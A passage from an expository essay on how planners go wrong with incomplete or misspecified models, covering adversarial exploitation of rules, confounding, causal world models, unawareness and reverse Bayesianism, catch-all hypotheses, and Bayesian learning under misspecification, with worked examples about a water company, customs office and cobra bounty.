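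An opponent can exploit a known rule without altering any product or lying. Manheim and Garrabrant give a formula for this, which a supplier to the water company could apply. The company scores products by their quality plus an error that the supplier can predict. Some of his products are overrated by 5 points and others underrated by 5, and within each group half earn him a high profit and half a low one. He offers only the overrated products with high profits and the underrated ones with low profits. Profit is unrelated to the company's error across all his products, but every overrated product on the list he offers earns him a high profit. The company picks from that list by score, so it tends to pick one of these.

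Adaptation and opposition are not always easy to tell apart. Manheim and Garrabrant classify the people who bred cobras for the bounty as adversarial, although the breeders wanted the money and presumably had no wish for more snakes. The planner had paid for dead cobras rather than for a smaller cobra population.

### Finding out which it is

An experiment exposes confounding most directly. If a lottery assigned the training programme to 100 of the 200 districts, prosperous districts would be about equally common in both groups. Any gap that remained would be due to chance, and in about 95% of such lotteries it would be less than 14 points, compared with the original 36. If the planner can't run a lottery but can record prosperity, it can compare districts with and without the programme, first among prosperous districts and then among the rest. In the table, neither comparison shows an effect.

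A trial may fail to reveal how people would adapt to a policy, because it may be too small or too short to change their situation. An experiment in one town, for example, will not change the inflation that a whole country expects. The results can also be misleading because the trial is temporary. By Lucas's reasoning, firms that know a tax credit will last one year will rush to use it, so the trial would greatly overstate the effect of a permanent credit.

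Comparing countries or periods with different policies is more informative, because the planner can check whether the relation itself differs between them. Lucas's model implies that the trade-off between inflation and output should be weaker where demand is more volatile, and he tested the model by checking this prediction. But countries also differ in many other ways, so confounding can return.

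Lucas wanted governments to adopt fixed rules and announce them in advance. If people understand a rule, economists have some hope of predicting their response, but they cannot predict how people will respond to a series of unexplained decisions. He concluded that policy makers who want to forecast how citizens will react "must take the latter into their confidence".

That advice suits a central bank better than a customs office. A secret trial of a rule will look excellent against opponents, and the rule will fail after it leaks. The office could pay people to try to smuggle parcels past it, or watch for a sudden increase in parcels just below the weight limit. It should also keep opening some light parcels at random. If it opens only heavy ones, it will find no contraband and may conclude that smuggling has stopped. Its later inspections will then seem to confirm this.

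### Models built to survive interventions

One could reply that only models of correlations fail in these ways. A *causal model* represents which variables directly affect which others, with probabilities for each variable given its direct causes. To predict the effects of an action, the planner sets one variable, ignores that variable's usual causes, and keeps every other mechanism as it was. A causal model of the districts has an arrow from prosperity to the programme and another from prosperity to success. Setting the programme to "on" everywhere does not change prosperity, and the model correctly predicts 60%. Lucas's remedy is similar in that economists would model how sellers form expectations, then recompute those expectations for each policy.

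Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that an agent needs a causal model to cope with enough changes in its environment. Their agent makes one decision, knowing how the environment has been altered. For almost all tasks of this kind, anyone who knows the reward function and the agent's best decisions under every alteration of a certain type can reconstruct the causal model of everything that affects the reward. If the agent's decisions fall slightly short of the best ones, the reconstruction is approximate, and its error grows in proportion to the agent's regret. They also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough for low regret.

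The proof uses the point at which the agent switches its bet. Suppose an agent earns 1 for correctly betting on whether a district will succeed. We tell it that we will force the programme on with probability q and otherwise force the district to fail. The true chance of success is 0.6q, so an optimal agent starts betting on success when q passes 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83. We can calculate the 60% from that switching point. Repeating the test with the programme forced off gives the same switching point, so the programme has no effect. An agent that relied on the confounded data would put the chance of success at 0.78q and switch at about 0.64. For any q between 0.64 and 0.83, it would bet on success when failure was more likely.

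So a record of good decisions under many different interventions is real evidence that a planner's model is causal, while good forecasts under one policy are not. Training on data from one policy may be unable to produce a causal model. The figures of 78% and 42% are equally consistent with the programme working and with prosperity explaining the whole difference. Richens and Everitt note that an agent can't learn the causal structure if its training data don't determine it.

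The theorems also require the agent to cope with alterations to every variable in the environment. This is demanding, but Richens and Everitt expect that coping with alterations to fewer variables would still require some causal knowledge. The agent's decision must also have no effect on the environment, which is true when it bets on a district but not when it runs a programme there. Richens and Everitt expected the result to extend to decisions that do affect the environment, and *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper whose title says that it does.

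More seriously, a causal model protects the planner only if it contains the relevant variables. A planner that doesn't know about prosperity can draw a diagram with one arrow, from the programme to success, and attach the probabilities 78% and 42%. This diagram has the form of a causal model, and it predicts a 78% success rate for a national rollout. Richens and Everitt avoid the problem by describing the environment with a set of variables that includes every common cause. They note that such a set always exists and that the agent needn't observe all of it. But the planner has no list of those variables to check its diagram against. Richens and Everitt's theorems also don't cover changes that add a new variable to the environment, such as smugglers' first use of a drone.

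## Possibilities the model does not contain

A customs officer who has never thought of drones has no opinion about how likely smugglers are to use them. An officer who had thought of drones and judged them unlikely could still ask what it would cost to detect them, and a strange buzzing over the fence might change his mind. Not having conceived of a possibility is called *unawareness*, which Pram and Schipper (2025), in *Mechanism Design under Unawareness*, describe as a lack of conception rather than a lack of information.

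The difference matters when evidence arrives. A planner normally revises its probability for a hypothesis H in the light of evidence E by Bayes' rule:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) · P(H) / P(E)

Suppose an officer gives a probability of one in a million to the existence of a ring of drone smugglers, then finds two independent clues, each a thousand times more likely if the ring exists than if it doesn't. The first clue raises his probability to about one in a thousand, and the second raises it to about one half. If he had started at zero, no number of clues would have raised his probability, because Bayes' rule multiplies by the prior probability, P(H). If he has never conceived of the ring, he has no P(H) to use. And if his model excludes the evidence itself, the probability of the evidence, P(E), is zero, and Bayes' rule would require him to divide by it.

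He could guard against the first problem by giving every possibility on his list at least a small probability, but this does not help with possibilities missing from the list. Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, observe that under Bayesian updating, new information can remove states from the set a person considers possible but never add them. In one of their examples, from the French attempt to build the Panama Canal, doctors stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, and mosquitoes carrying yellow fever bred in the bowls. The doctors knew about water and about the fever, but had no idea that one could lead to the other.

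Even a clear warning may not get through to someone who lacks the concept. In *Do You Know What I Mean?*, Guerdjikova, Piermont and Quiggin (2026) imagine two people discussing the price of oil. The first thinks in steps of 10 dollars and the second in steps of 100 yuan, or 15 dollars. If the second predicts a price between 500 and 700 yuan (75 to 105 dollars), the first lacks the distinctions to express that range exactly, but he can safely take it to mean 70 to 110 dollars and so understand roughly what he heard.

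Suppose only the second person realizes the price can fall below zero, as it briefly did early in the Covid pandemic. When she warns of a price "below 200 yuan", he takes her to mean between 0 and 30 dollars. If he has agreed to buy a barrel for 5 dollars, he will think he can lose at most 5 dollars, but at a price of −20 dollars he would lose 25.

### Why a list of states cannot show its own gaps

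One might hope to record the gap inside the model, by adding states in which the planner is unaware of something. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, showed that models of the usual kind leave no room for this. Their example is a man who signs a contract for a new house without foreseeing that city regulations might forbid the driveway he wants. (They took it from the economist Oliver Hart, who had overlooked the same thing when planning his own home.)

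In the usual models, an event is a set of states, and a person knows that an event has occurred if it occurs in every state he considers possible. Dekel and colleagues set three requirements for being unaware of an event such as the driveway ban:

1. A person who is unaware of the ban does not know of it, and does not know that he doesn't know of it.
2. Nobody can know that he is unaware of the ban in particular.
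3. A person who is unaware of the ban is also unaware of being unaware of it.

The usual models also assume that people know whatever is true in every state. This assumption and the three requirements conflict if anybody is unaware of anything. Let U stand for "the man is unaware of the ban", and suppose U is true. The third requirement implies that he is unaware of U. The first requirement, applied to U, then implies that he does not know that he doesn't know U. But the second requirement makes "he doesn't know U" true in every state, so the models assume he knows that he doesn't know U. The same contradiction arises if we replace the ban with any other event.

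Dropping the assumption that people know whatever is true in every state does not help much if we still assume that they know whatever follows from the things they know. Whatever is true in every state follows from anything the man knows, so if he knows even one thing, he knows that too, and the contradiction returns. The only way to avoid it is to assume he knows nothing, but a man who forgot about a driveway still knows other things.

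Economists had hoped to do better with models in which people fail to notice their own ignorance. Dekel and colleagues test such a model with a story about Sherlock Holmes. If a man breaks in, the dog barks, and if a dog breaks in, the cat howls. One night neither animal makes a sound. Holmes concludes that nobody broke in, but Watson misses the significance of the silence and still considers all three states possible. Watson doesn't know that a man broke in, and doesn't know that he doesn't know it, so he seems unaware of a human intruder. But in this model, the only state in which Watson is unaware of a human intruder is the one in which nobody broke in, and he is aware of that possibility. He is therefore aware of being unaware of a human intruder, which violates the third requirement.

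Others dispute how much the result rules out. Rathke (2023), in *On the state-space model of unawareness*, argues that a person who is unaware of something cannot know everything that is true in every state, so nobody should try to refute the model by assuming that they can. *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness* (2016) distinguishes three notions of awareness and finds no reason to think that ordinary state spaces fail for two of them.

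These replies may work for people, but I doubt they help a planner that computes probabilities. Such a planner always assigns a total probability of 1 to its complete list of states. If we read "knows" as "is certain", the planner knows whatever is true in every state, and the contradiction still follows.

Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2004), in *Interactive Unawareness*, avoid the contradiction with a more general kind of state space. Pram and Schipper use several levels of awareness, and a person at one level can reason only about that level and the ones below it. An analyst who can see all the levels can use such a model to describe what a planner has missed, but the planner can't use it to find out, because the missing possibility belongs to a level it can't reason about.

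### Making room for a discovery

People discover possibilities that their models omit, and then they need a way to add them. Karni and Vierø define each state by the consequence that every act would have, so two acts and two consequences make 2² = 4 states. Discovering a third consequence raises the number to 3² = 9, five of them new. Discovering a third act instead raises it to 2³ = 8, because each old state splits in two. In their examples, Columbus discovered a new consequence when he sailed for India and found a continent, while the inventors of option trading discovered a new act, a different way to make or lose money.

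They propose a rule for revising probabilities after a discovery, called *reverse Bayesianism*. New states take their probability from the old ones in proportion, so that the ratios among the old ones stay the same. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) states the rule as a formula, where E and F are any two old events and π₀ and π₁ are their probabilities before and after the discovery:

π₁(E) / π₁(F) = π₀(E) / π₀(F)

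Suppose the water company's treatment depends on an electric pump that spreads the copper. The planner gives success a probability of 90%, pump failure 6% and power failure 4%. An engineer then discovers that mussels can clog the intake pipe, which nobody had considered, and judges that this has a 10% chance of stopping the treatment. The three original outcomes now total 90%, so each probability is multiplied by 0.9. Success falls to 81%, pump failure to 5.4% and power failure to 3.6%. Pump failure is still 1.5 times as likely as power failure.

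Adding a possibility is the reverse of eliminating one. If the company later fits a screen that keeps mussels out, ordinary Bayesian updating divides the probabilities of the three original possibilities by 0.9, which returns them to 90%, 6% and 4%.

The rule is practical because the company needn't discard everything it believed about pumps and power when it learns about mussels. But the 10% came from the engineer, not the rule. If she had said 1%, confidence would have fallen only to 89.1%, and if she had said 30%, it would have fallen to 63%. That number affects a planner's overall confidence far more than how the remaining probability is divided among the old outcomes.

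### When the old ratios should change

Whether to keep the ratios depends on how the new possibility relates to the old ones and on where the old figures came from. Keeping them is right if mussels clog the pipe before a treatment starts and the clogging doesn't depend on the state of the pump or the power supply. The old model then correctly describes the 90% of treatments in which mussels don't clog the pipe.

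But suppose that mussels take weeks to clog the pipe, while pumps and power supplies fail early. The mussels can then spoil only treatments that would otherwise have worked. If they spoil a tenth of those, they cause 9% of all treatments to fail, and the figures for the pump and the power supply should not change.

Or suppose the 90% came from a record of 100 earlier treatments, 90 of which worked. If the mussels were there all along, the record already includes the damage they do. Discovering them then shows only that engineers blamed some failures on the wrong cause. If mussels caused half the failures that engineers attributed to the pump, the chance of success is still 90%.

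| Outcome | Before the discovery | Mussels act first | Mussels act last | Record already includes mussels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 90% | 81% | 81% | 90% |
| Pump failure | 6% | 5.4% | 6% | 3% |
| Power failure | 4% | 3.6% | 4% | 4% |
| Mussels | not listed | 10% | 9% | 3% |

Only the first of the three revised columns obeys reverse Bayesianism. The last column also shows why a planner should not automatically lower its confidence after every discovery. A planner whose 90% is an observed success rate has less reason to lower it after discovering a new cause of failure than a planner who reached 90% by listing the causes of failure and subtracting their probabilities from 100%. This holds only while conditions, including the number of mussels, stay the same.

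A discovery can also bring ordinary evidence with it. *Unforeseen Evidence* generalizes the rule by letting a person first add the new possibility and then do a standard Bayesian update. Suppose the engineer learned about the mussels from an inspection report that also mentions shell fragments in the pump. Under reverse Bayesianism, her probabilities become 81% for success, 5.4% for pump failure, 3.6% for power failure and 10% for the new possibility. If such a report is twice as likely when the pump is about to fail as otherwise, she should then double the weight of pump failure and rescale. Success falls to 77% and pump failure rises to 10%. Pump failure is now three times as likely as power failure, up from 1.5 times, so an observer who compared only her first and last opinions would think she had broken the rule.

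Other discoveries make some old states impossible, and Valenzuela-Stookey extends Karni and Vierø's theory to cover these cases. For example, a doctor who learns that mosquitoes carry yellow fever may have to abandon an explanation that had seemed likely, rather than just lower its probability along with the rest.

Someone who reveals a new possibility may have a motive for doing so. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) considers a buyer who is unaware of some of the costs that a supplier might have. Suppose the buyer is a water company, and a contractor tells it about a kind of rock that makes digging very expensive. If only a contractor with medium or high costs would gain by raising the subject, the company can infer that his costs are not low. The ratio it previously assigned between the probabilities of low and medium costs then no longer holds. The paper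 therefore keeps the old ratios only among the possibilities that the buyer cannot rule out after the disclosure.

People may also change their probabilities when the same possibilities are described in more detail. Karni and Vierø discuss a model by Ahn and Ergin that allows for this. In it, a person might give "some mechanical fault" a probability of 5%, but give 3% each to a broken shaft, a worn seal and a seized bearing when she considers them one by one, for a total of 9%. Karni and Vierø's own rule requires the parts to add up to the 5% she gave the whole. This makes her probabilities consistent, but she cannot use the rule to determine whether 5% was too low because she had forgotten about bearings or 9% is too high because a long list is alarming.

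### Allowing for what has no name

All these rules apply after a discovery, but a planner acting today would like to allow for discoveries it has not yet made.

The company can allow for possibilities its model omits without knowing what they are, if it has some idea how they would affect its confidence. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) reports a proposal by Steele and Stefánsson that a person's current probability should equal the probability she expects to have after the changes in awareness she anticipates. Suppose the company thinks there is an even chance that an outside review would uncover a new cause of failure as serious as the mussels. It then expects its confidence after the review to be 0.5 × 81% + 0.5 × 90% = 85.5%. By this principle, it should already be 85.5% confident, whether or not it holds the review.

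The principle does not always justify pessimism, because a review can also uncover new ways for a plan to succeed or show that a feared failure can't happen. A planner with no reason to expect more bad surprises than good ones should keep its confidence at the same level, but be less sure that it will stay there. When a search selected the plan for its high score, bad surprises are more likely than good ones, because overlooking a cause of failure raises a plan's score and overlooking a way to succeed lowers it.

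Another method is to add a *catch-all* hypothesis, "something else happens", to the list. London and Mohseni mention this device for acts that nobody has yet contemplated. Discovering a new act then means splitting the catch-all. The same method works for causes of failure. If the company had set aside 10% for "something else", it could move 4% of that to mussels when it learned about them and keep 6% in reserve, without changing its old figures.

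Suppose the company gives "something else" a 10% probability, and the plan succeeds 90% of the time when one of the listed possibilities holds. The plan's chance of success under "something else" could be anything from 0 to 100%, so its overall chance is between 0.9 × 90% = 81% and 81% + 10% = 91%. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, uses the same arithmetic for surveys with missing answers. If nothing is known about the people who did not reply, the range of possible results is as wide as their share of the sample.

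A range of ten points is tolerable, but it can widen dramatically when evidence comes in. To apply Bayes' rule, the company needs to know how likely the evidence would be under each hypothesis. Under "something else", that likelihood is an average over all the unnamed possibilities, weighted by how probable each of them is:

P(E | something else) = Σ P(E | Hᵢ) · P(Hᵢ | something else)

The company can't compute this sum because it can't name a single Hᵢ. Suppose the algae are still spreading five days after the treatment, which had only a 1% chance if the listed possibilities were complete. If that outcome would be impossible under "something else", the probability of "something else" falls from 10% to zero. If it would be certain, the probability rises to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01) = 92%. Guessing a likelihood of 10% gives 53%, and guessing 50% gives 85%.

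So the catch-all gives the planner the least information after an observation that its model can't easily explain, which is when the planner most needs it. But any guess above 1% for the catch-all's likelihood still increases the company's suspicion that something is missing, and a likelihood below 1% would be strange for a hypothesis that covers so much. The evidence also changes the relative probabilities of the listed hypotheses in the usual way. The company can't say precisely how much to trust the whole list, but it can say whether the spread of the algae points to the pump rather than the power supply, because the catch-all drops out of that comparison.

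The formal treatment by Guerdjikova and colleagues has a similar limit. They add one all-encompassing event to a person's language, which covers everything he is aware of and possibly more. He can divide this event only as far as his existing vocabulary allows, and it may have no negation.

### A value for unknown outcomes

A planner must also decide how good or bad the unknown would be. According to *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (2024), Karni and Vierø extended their approach in 2017 to people who know there are things they are unaware of and hold beliefs about becoming aware of more. *Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) does something similar for planners with causal models.

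Halpern and colleagues' planner starts with a set of causal models that it thinks might be true. If it observes something that none of them can explain, it adopts fallback beliefs, which lets it update without dividing by zero. However, they describe these beliefs as the analyst's account of how the planner would react, not as something the planner has in mind, so the analyst has to supply the missing model.

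They apply this to the story of the cobra bounty. Without a bounty there is one unit of snakes, and the Governor's utility is −2. He believes that a bounty would lead people to hunt the snakes to zero, leaving only the cost of the bounty, so he expects a utility of −1. He does not consider that people might breed cobras. The snake population doubles and he still pays the bounty, so his utility is −5. Since he cannot explain the extra snakes with any of his models, he switches to his fallback beliefs and withdraws the bounty.

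A more cautious Governor would have suspected beforehand that he was missing something. Halpern and colleagues model such a person with two extra quantities. One, ξ(a), is the chance that action a leads to a surprise that he can't foresee. The other, v*, is the value he puts on such a surprise. If we ignore later decisions, an action is then worth

ξ(a) · v* + (1 − ξ(a)) · (value according to his models).

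Suppose the Governor sees no chance of surprise if he does nothing, and sets v* at −5. The bounty is then worth −5ξ − (1 − ξ) = −1 − 4ξ, which beats −2 only if the chance of a surprise is below 25%. If he sets v* at −10, the chance must be below about 11%. But if he thinks of surprises as opportunities and sets v* at 0, a possible surprise makes the bounty more attractive. Awareness of unawareness can therefore make a planner either cautious or adventurous, depending on v*. Halpern and colleagues stress the adventurous case, and note that the unknown becomes appealing mainly when the known options are poor.

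The formula lets actions differ in how likely they are to cause surprises, but it uses the same v* for every action, so it treats all surprises as equally bad. A surprise from a larger bounty counts the same as one from a small trial in one village. That seems wrong for most large plans, because a planner may know that a failure would be irreversible or affect a whole city without knowing what would cause it. Letting v* vary with the action would be easy, but the planner would then have more numbers to guess.

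The theory does not supply v* or ξ. Halpern and colleagues call v* the agent's "best guess", and they let ξ change with experience without specifying how. A planner might base ξ on how often earlier plans ran into something nobody had listed. This works best when the new plan resembles the earlier ones. For example, ten years of ordinary copper doses without a surprise provide little evidence about the effects of an untried dose.

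### Whether to stay with the list

One could conclude that numbers for the unknown are so arbitrary that planners should do without them. In current decision theory, as Manski describes it, the decision maker lists every state that could occur, and the theory leaves out "unknown unknowns" that are not on the list. Manski opens his paper by quoting John Stuart Mill on hypotheses that "our minds are unfitted to conceive", but he calls the possibility of alternatives that nobody has conceived "hugely difficult" and does not try to deal with it.

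There is a good reason for this restraint. Manski wants a list of states to rest on plausible theory and available data, so that other people can examine it and disagree with particular entries. Nobody can examine an entry like "something else" in that way. He also holds that stronger assumptions make conclusions less credible, and putting the chance of a surprise at 10% rather than 2% or 40% is a strong assumption.

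By that standard, however, treating the list as complete is a strong assumption too. A planner that leaves out the catch-all has in effect set its probability at exactly zero, which is harder to defend than almost any other number. I think leaving it out is reasonable when the planner only has to rank plans that are about equally familiar, because the unknown then probably affects them all in much the same way. It is not reasonable when the planner reports a 97% chance of success or compares a familiar plan with an untried one, and giving a rough range for the catch-all would be more honest.

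A planner can also shrink the catch-all by asking others what they have thought of. Pram and Schipper study this in competitive bidding. In their example, a job consists of three items, a, b and c. The first bidder is aware only of a and b and offers to do them for 23 + 41 = 64. The second is aware only of b and c and offers to do them for 38 + 29 = 67. A buyer who took the lower bid would choose the first bidder and then find that the price did not cover c.

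In their procedure, a mediator pools the items in the two bids and announces the full list. Each bidder must then add whatever was missing from his bid without changing the rest. The first bidder might price c at 16, which raises his bid to 80. The rounds continue until nobody has anything to add. Pram and Schipper show that, with suitable payments, bidders do best by reporting truthfully, and that the outcome is efficient given everything the participants are collectively aware of. The buyer doesn't need to know the full list in advance.

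The water company could do the same by asking a biologist, an electrician and the people who fish in the reservoir how the treatment might fail. It would learn less from asking five copies of the same planning program, which probably all omit the same possibilities. If the job has a fourth item that no bidder has thought of, the bidders will agree on the list and their final bids will still be too low.

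## Why more data may not correct a wrong model

A planner may learn that its hypotheses are incomplete when it observes something they all rule out. If they allow for everything it observes, it gets no such signal, even when all of them are wrong. It can then keep updating by Bayes' rule and become almost certain of a false hypothesis.

The usual guarantee that Bayesian learning finds the truth depends on *realizability*. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) defines this as the assumption that the process generating the observations has at least some probability in the planner's prior. That probability can be very low. Suppose the water company tries a new treatment on many small ponds, and it works half the time. The company's program includes three possible success rates, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7. It initially gives 0.5 a probability of only 1% and splits the rest equally between the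 other two. After about 190 treatments, 0.5 is as probable as 0.4, and after 500 it is about 550 times as probable. If the initial probability of 0.5 had been one in a million, it would have taken about 640 treatments to become as probable as 0.4.

### Certainty about the closest hypothesis

Now take 0.5 off the list. Perhaps the program's builders knew of two strains of algae, one that the treatment clears 40% of the time and one that it clears 70% of the time, but the ponds contain a third. The program starts by giving the two rates equal probabilities. A failure is twice as likely at 0.4 as at 0.7, so each failure doubles the odds in favour of 0.4. Each success multiplies those odds by 0.4/0.7, or 0.57. On average, a treatment therefore adds

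½ ln(0.6/0.3) + ½ ln(0.4/0.7) = 0.067

to the logarithm of the odds. After 100 treatments the total is about 6.7, which means odds of roughly 800 to 1. The program is now 99.9% sure of a success rate that is wrong.

After 100 treatments, luck can still put 0.7 ahead. This happens if at least 56 of them work, which has about a 14% chance. After 1,000 treatments, the chance that 0.7 is ahead is below 1 in 2,000.

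The program ends up favouring 0.4 because 0.4 is closer to the truth in relative entropy. If p gives the true probabilities of the outcomes x and q gives a hypothesis's probabilities, the relative entropy is

Σ p(x) · ln[p(x)/q(x)].

It is 0.020 for the hypothesis of 0.4 and 0.087 for the hypothesis of 0.7. The difference, 0.067, is the amount each treatment adds to the log odds.

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that, under certain conditions, a Bayesian's beliefs end up confined to a particular set of hypotheses even if none of them is true. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, showed that in a broad class of models the probability gathers near the hypotheses with the lowest relative entropy from the truth.

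If several hypotheses tie for closest, the planner may never settle on one. Berk gives an example in which beliefs never converge. The same thing happens in the ponds if the program's two rates are 0.4 and 0.6. Each success multiplies the odds for 0.6 by 1.5, and each failure divides them by 1.5. An excess of ten successes or ten failures is ordinary in 100 treatments, and it produces odds of 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1. The program will keep switching forever between being confident of one rate and being confident of the other.

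False certainty can cost money. Suppose an insurer offers the company a policy that costs 55 and pays 100 if the next treatment fails. Half of the treatments fail, so the policy is worth 50 and the company should refuse it. Before it has any data, the program (with the original rates of 0.4 and 0.7) puts the chance of failure at 45% and refuses. After 100 treatments, it puts the chance at about 60% and buys the policy, calculating an expected gain of 5 when the average result is a loss of 5. If it buys 1,000 such policies, it will lose about 5,000, and the results of those treatments will make it even more certain of 0.4.

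A company sure of 0.7 would have valued the policy at 30 and rightly refused it, so by following the evidence the program has moved away from the hypothesis that was better for this decision. At a price of 45, though, the policy is a good buy, and only a company that believes in 0.4 would take it. The program's error can do harm only at prices from 50 to 60. Relative entropy measures how well a hypothesis fits the data, and it doesn't depend on the price.

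Bayesian learning still has one guarantee without realizability. Demski and Garrabrant explain that if we score predictions by the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, a Bayesian's total score never falls far behind that of any hypothesis on its list. The shortfall is at most ln(1/prior). For the ponds, this is ln 2, or 0.69, over any number of treatments. But this guarantees only that the program will predict about as well as 0.4 does, and 0.4 is the hypothesis that loses money. Demski and Garrabrant add that, without realizability, a planner's probabilities may be miscalibrated and its estimates of averages may be arbitrarily bad.

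### When the plan produces the evidence

The ponds gave the same results whatever the company believed, but a planner often gets its data from actions it chose based on its beliefs.

Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, extended Berk's result to this situation. A strategy is a Berk–Nash equilibrium if it meets two conditions:

1. The strategy is the best one given the planner's beliefs.
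2. Those beliefs include only the hypotheses closest to the truth in relative entropy, where each action counts in proportion to how often the strategy takes it.

The planner's strategy determines which data it sees, those data determine which hypothesis fits best, and that hypothesis makes the strategy look best. Esponda and Pouzo prove that if the behaviour of Bayesian learners converges, it converges to an equilibrium of this kind, though it may never converge.

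One of their examples is an instructor who ignores regression to the mean. A student performs twice, and the two scores are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. After the first performance, the instructor either praises or criticizes the student, but her feedback has no effect on the second score. She believes that the second score is the sum of the first score, an effect of her feedback, and chance. She wants the second score to be high, but her reputation suffers if she criticizes a good performance or praises a bad one.

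Suppose she begins honestly, praising scores above 0 and criticizing the rest. The students she criticizes had an average first score of −0.80, and their second scores average 0, so she concludes that criticism adds 0.80. She likewise concludes that praise takes away 0.80, so criticism seems better by 1.60. If the penalty for a dishonest comment is 1.81 times the size of the score, she'll decide that dishonest criticism is worthwhile for scores up to 1.60/1.81 = 0.88. She then praises only scores above 0.88, which tend to drop the most, and the apparent advantage of criticism rises to 1.76. She raises her cutoff again, and it settles at 1. At that point she criticizes 84% of performances, including most of the good ones, which damages her reputation without improving anybody's score.

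Data from more students would not change her mind, because the error is in the form of her model. If she predicted the second score by multiplying the first by an unknown factor, instead of assuming that factor to be one, she would learn that the factor and the effects of her feedback are both zero.

Her data do contain signs of the error, since the second scores are unrelated to the first and her model predicts a relationship. In a *self-confirming equilibrium* there are no such signs. The planner's beliefs match everything it observes and are wrong only about what would happen if it acted differently. Halpern and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary tribe that performs a ritual before dawn every day, believing that otherwise the sun wouldn't rise. The tribe has never missed a day, so its prediction has never failed. A water company can make the same mistake. Its default treatment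 might work 60% of the time and a new one 80%. If the company believes the new one works only 50% of the time, it will stay with the default and keep collecting data only about the default.

A planner that suspects its model is wrong may still fail to correct it. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, a master's thesis by Formenti (2026), studies players who fear that none of their conjectures about one another is correct, and who therefore place less value on actions that would do badly if a conjecture were somewhat wrong. Formenti proves that any equilibrium that survives under rich feedback also survives under poorer feedback, because poorer feedback refutes fewer conjectures. Increasing the players' fear has no such consistent effect on which equilibria survive.

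In one of Formenti's examples, a player chooses between a sure payoff of 0.5 and a risky action that yields 1 if the other player makes a certain move and 0 otherwise. The other player always makes that move, and the first player sees this and believes it. With mild fear, the risky action scores 0.75 and the player takes it. With greater fear, its score can drop to 0.3, and the player takes the sure 0.5 instead of the 1 it would have received, even though all the evidence supports its correct belief. Fear changes how the player values its options without giving it any new information. Formenti does not model how players learn, so these results show which outcomes could be stable but not how likely players are to reach them.

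Formenti's conditions are stricter than Esponda and Pouzo's in one respect, because they require a conjecture to predict the player's feedback exactly, whereas a Berk–Nash belief only has to be the closest fit available. The tribe's belief would meet this requirement, but the program's belief in 0.4 and the instructor's belief in criticism would not.

### An agent smaller than its world

The obvious fix in the pond example is to add 0.5 to the list. A planner could likewise try to secure realizability by considering many more hypotheses, but Demski and Garrabrant argue that no agent can achieve this for the whole world. An agent is part of the world, so a fully detailed model of the world would have to include a fully detailed model of the agent. That part alone would be as big as the agent, leaving the agent no room to model anything else.

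An agent that is part of its world and smaller than it differs from AIXI, a mathematical ideal that gives some probability to every environment a computer could simulate. AIXI meets the realizability assumption in all of those environments, but no computer can run it, so it could not exist inside any of them. Its guarantees apply to an agent that is outside its world and larger than that world.

To update on an observation, an agent must do more than store the right laws of nature. A small agent might be able to store them, since a short program can generate an enormous world, but it must also calculate how probable the observation is under those laws. To do that, it would have to simulate a world that contains the agent doing the calculation.

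A model can be wrong for reasons other than its limited size. Demski and Garrabrant describe someone who wants to map the final route of an unfinished road. The builders will see the map and choose a different route to prove it wrong, so any map they see will be false, however much paper the mapmaker has.

The argument rules out a perfect model of everything, but a small planner can still have a true hypothesis about a narrow question. For example, "half of the treatments work" takes up almost no memory and could be exactly right about the ponds. Whether that hypothesis stays true depends on things it leaves out, such as the weather and the arrival of new strains, and the planner cannot include them all. Realizability is a reasonable assumption for a coin or a well-understood machine, but much less reasonable for a plan that changes a whole reservoir.

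### False models that lead to good choices

A false hypothesis can also be good enough for a planner if it leads to the same choice as a true one. Esponda and Pouzo show that this can happen to a worker who pays a progressive tax but believes that each extra unit of income is taxed at the same rate.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the effort of earning an average income of x is as bad for a worker as losing 0.1x² of income, and that the tax on an income of z is 0.1z². When she earns 2.5 on average, small chance variations in her income let her learn that tax takes 50% of any small increase. She wrongly thinks this rate applies at every income, but she still chooses to earn 2.5, which is the best choice. A second worker assumes that tax is proportional to income, and so mistakes her average rate for the rate on extra income. She settles at 3.3, where her average rate is 33% but tax takes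 67% of any small increase, and ends up about 11% worse off than the first worker.

Both models are false, but the first is right about the one quantity that the worker's choice depends on, at the income where the worker makes that choice. Its success there is little evidence that it will be right about larger changes, for the same reason that the straight line fitted to small copper doses failed at large ones.

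### Checking the fit and slowing the updates

Such a planner might still find its error through a *predictive check*, which compares its favoured hypothesis with the data. Suppose that 200 of 400 pond treatments have worked. The odds then favour a success rate of 0.4 over 0.7 by about 400 billion to 1. But at a rate of 0.4, the expected number of successes is 160, give or take about 10, and the chance of 200 or more is below 1 in 10,000. At a rate of 0.7, the expected number is 280, which is even further off. The planner could learn from the check that both hypotheses are bad, which the odds can't show because they only compare the two with each other. The check still wouldn't identify a third strain as the cause.

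A check can detect only the kind of misfit it tests for. If the instructor compared her model's prediction with the average second score of the students she criticized, the two would match exactly, because she estimated the effect of criticism from that average. To find her error, she would have to check whether students with higher first scores also had higher second scores. The tribe could not find its error with any check on existing data, and would have to skip the ritual once.

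Checks also need time to detect a wrong model. The company's program starts buying the insurance policy at a price of 55 when its odds for a success rate of 0.4 reach 5 to 1, which takes about 24 treatments. By then it will have seen about 12 successes, compared with the 9.6 expected at that rate. The difference is one standard deviation, so no sensible check would raise an alarm.

*Tempered* updating gives the check more time. Instead of multiplying the prior by the likelihood of the data, the planner multiplies it by the likelihood raised to a power w:

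new probability ∝ prior × likelihoodʷ

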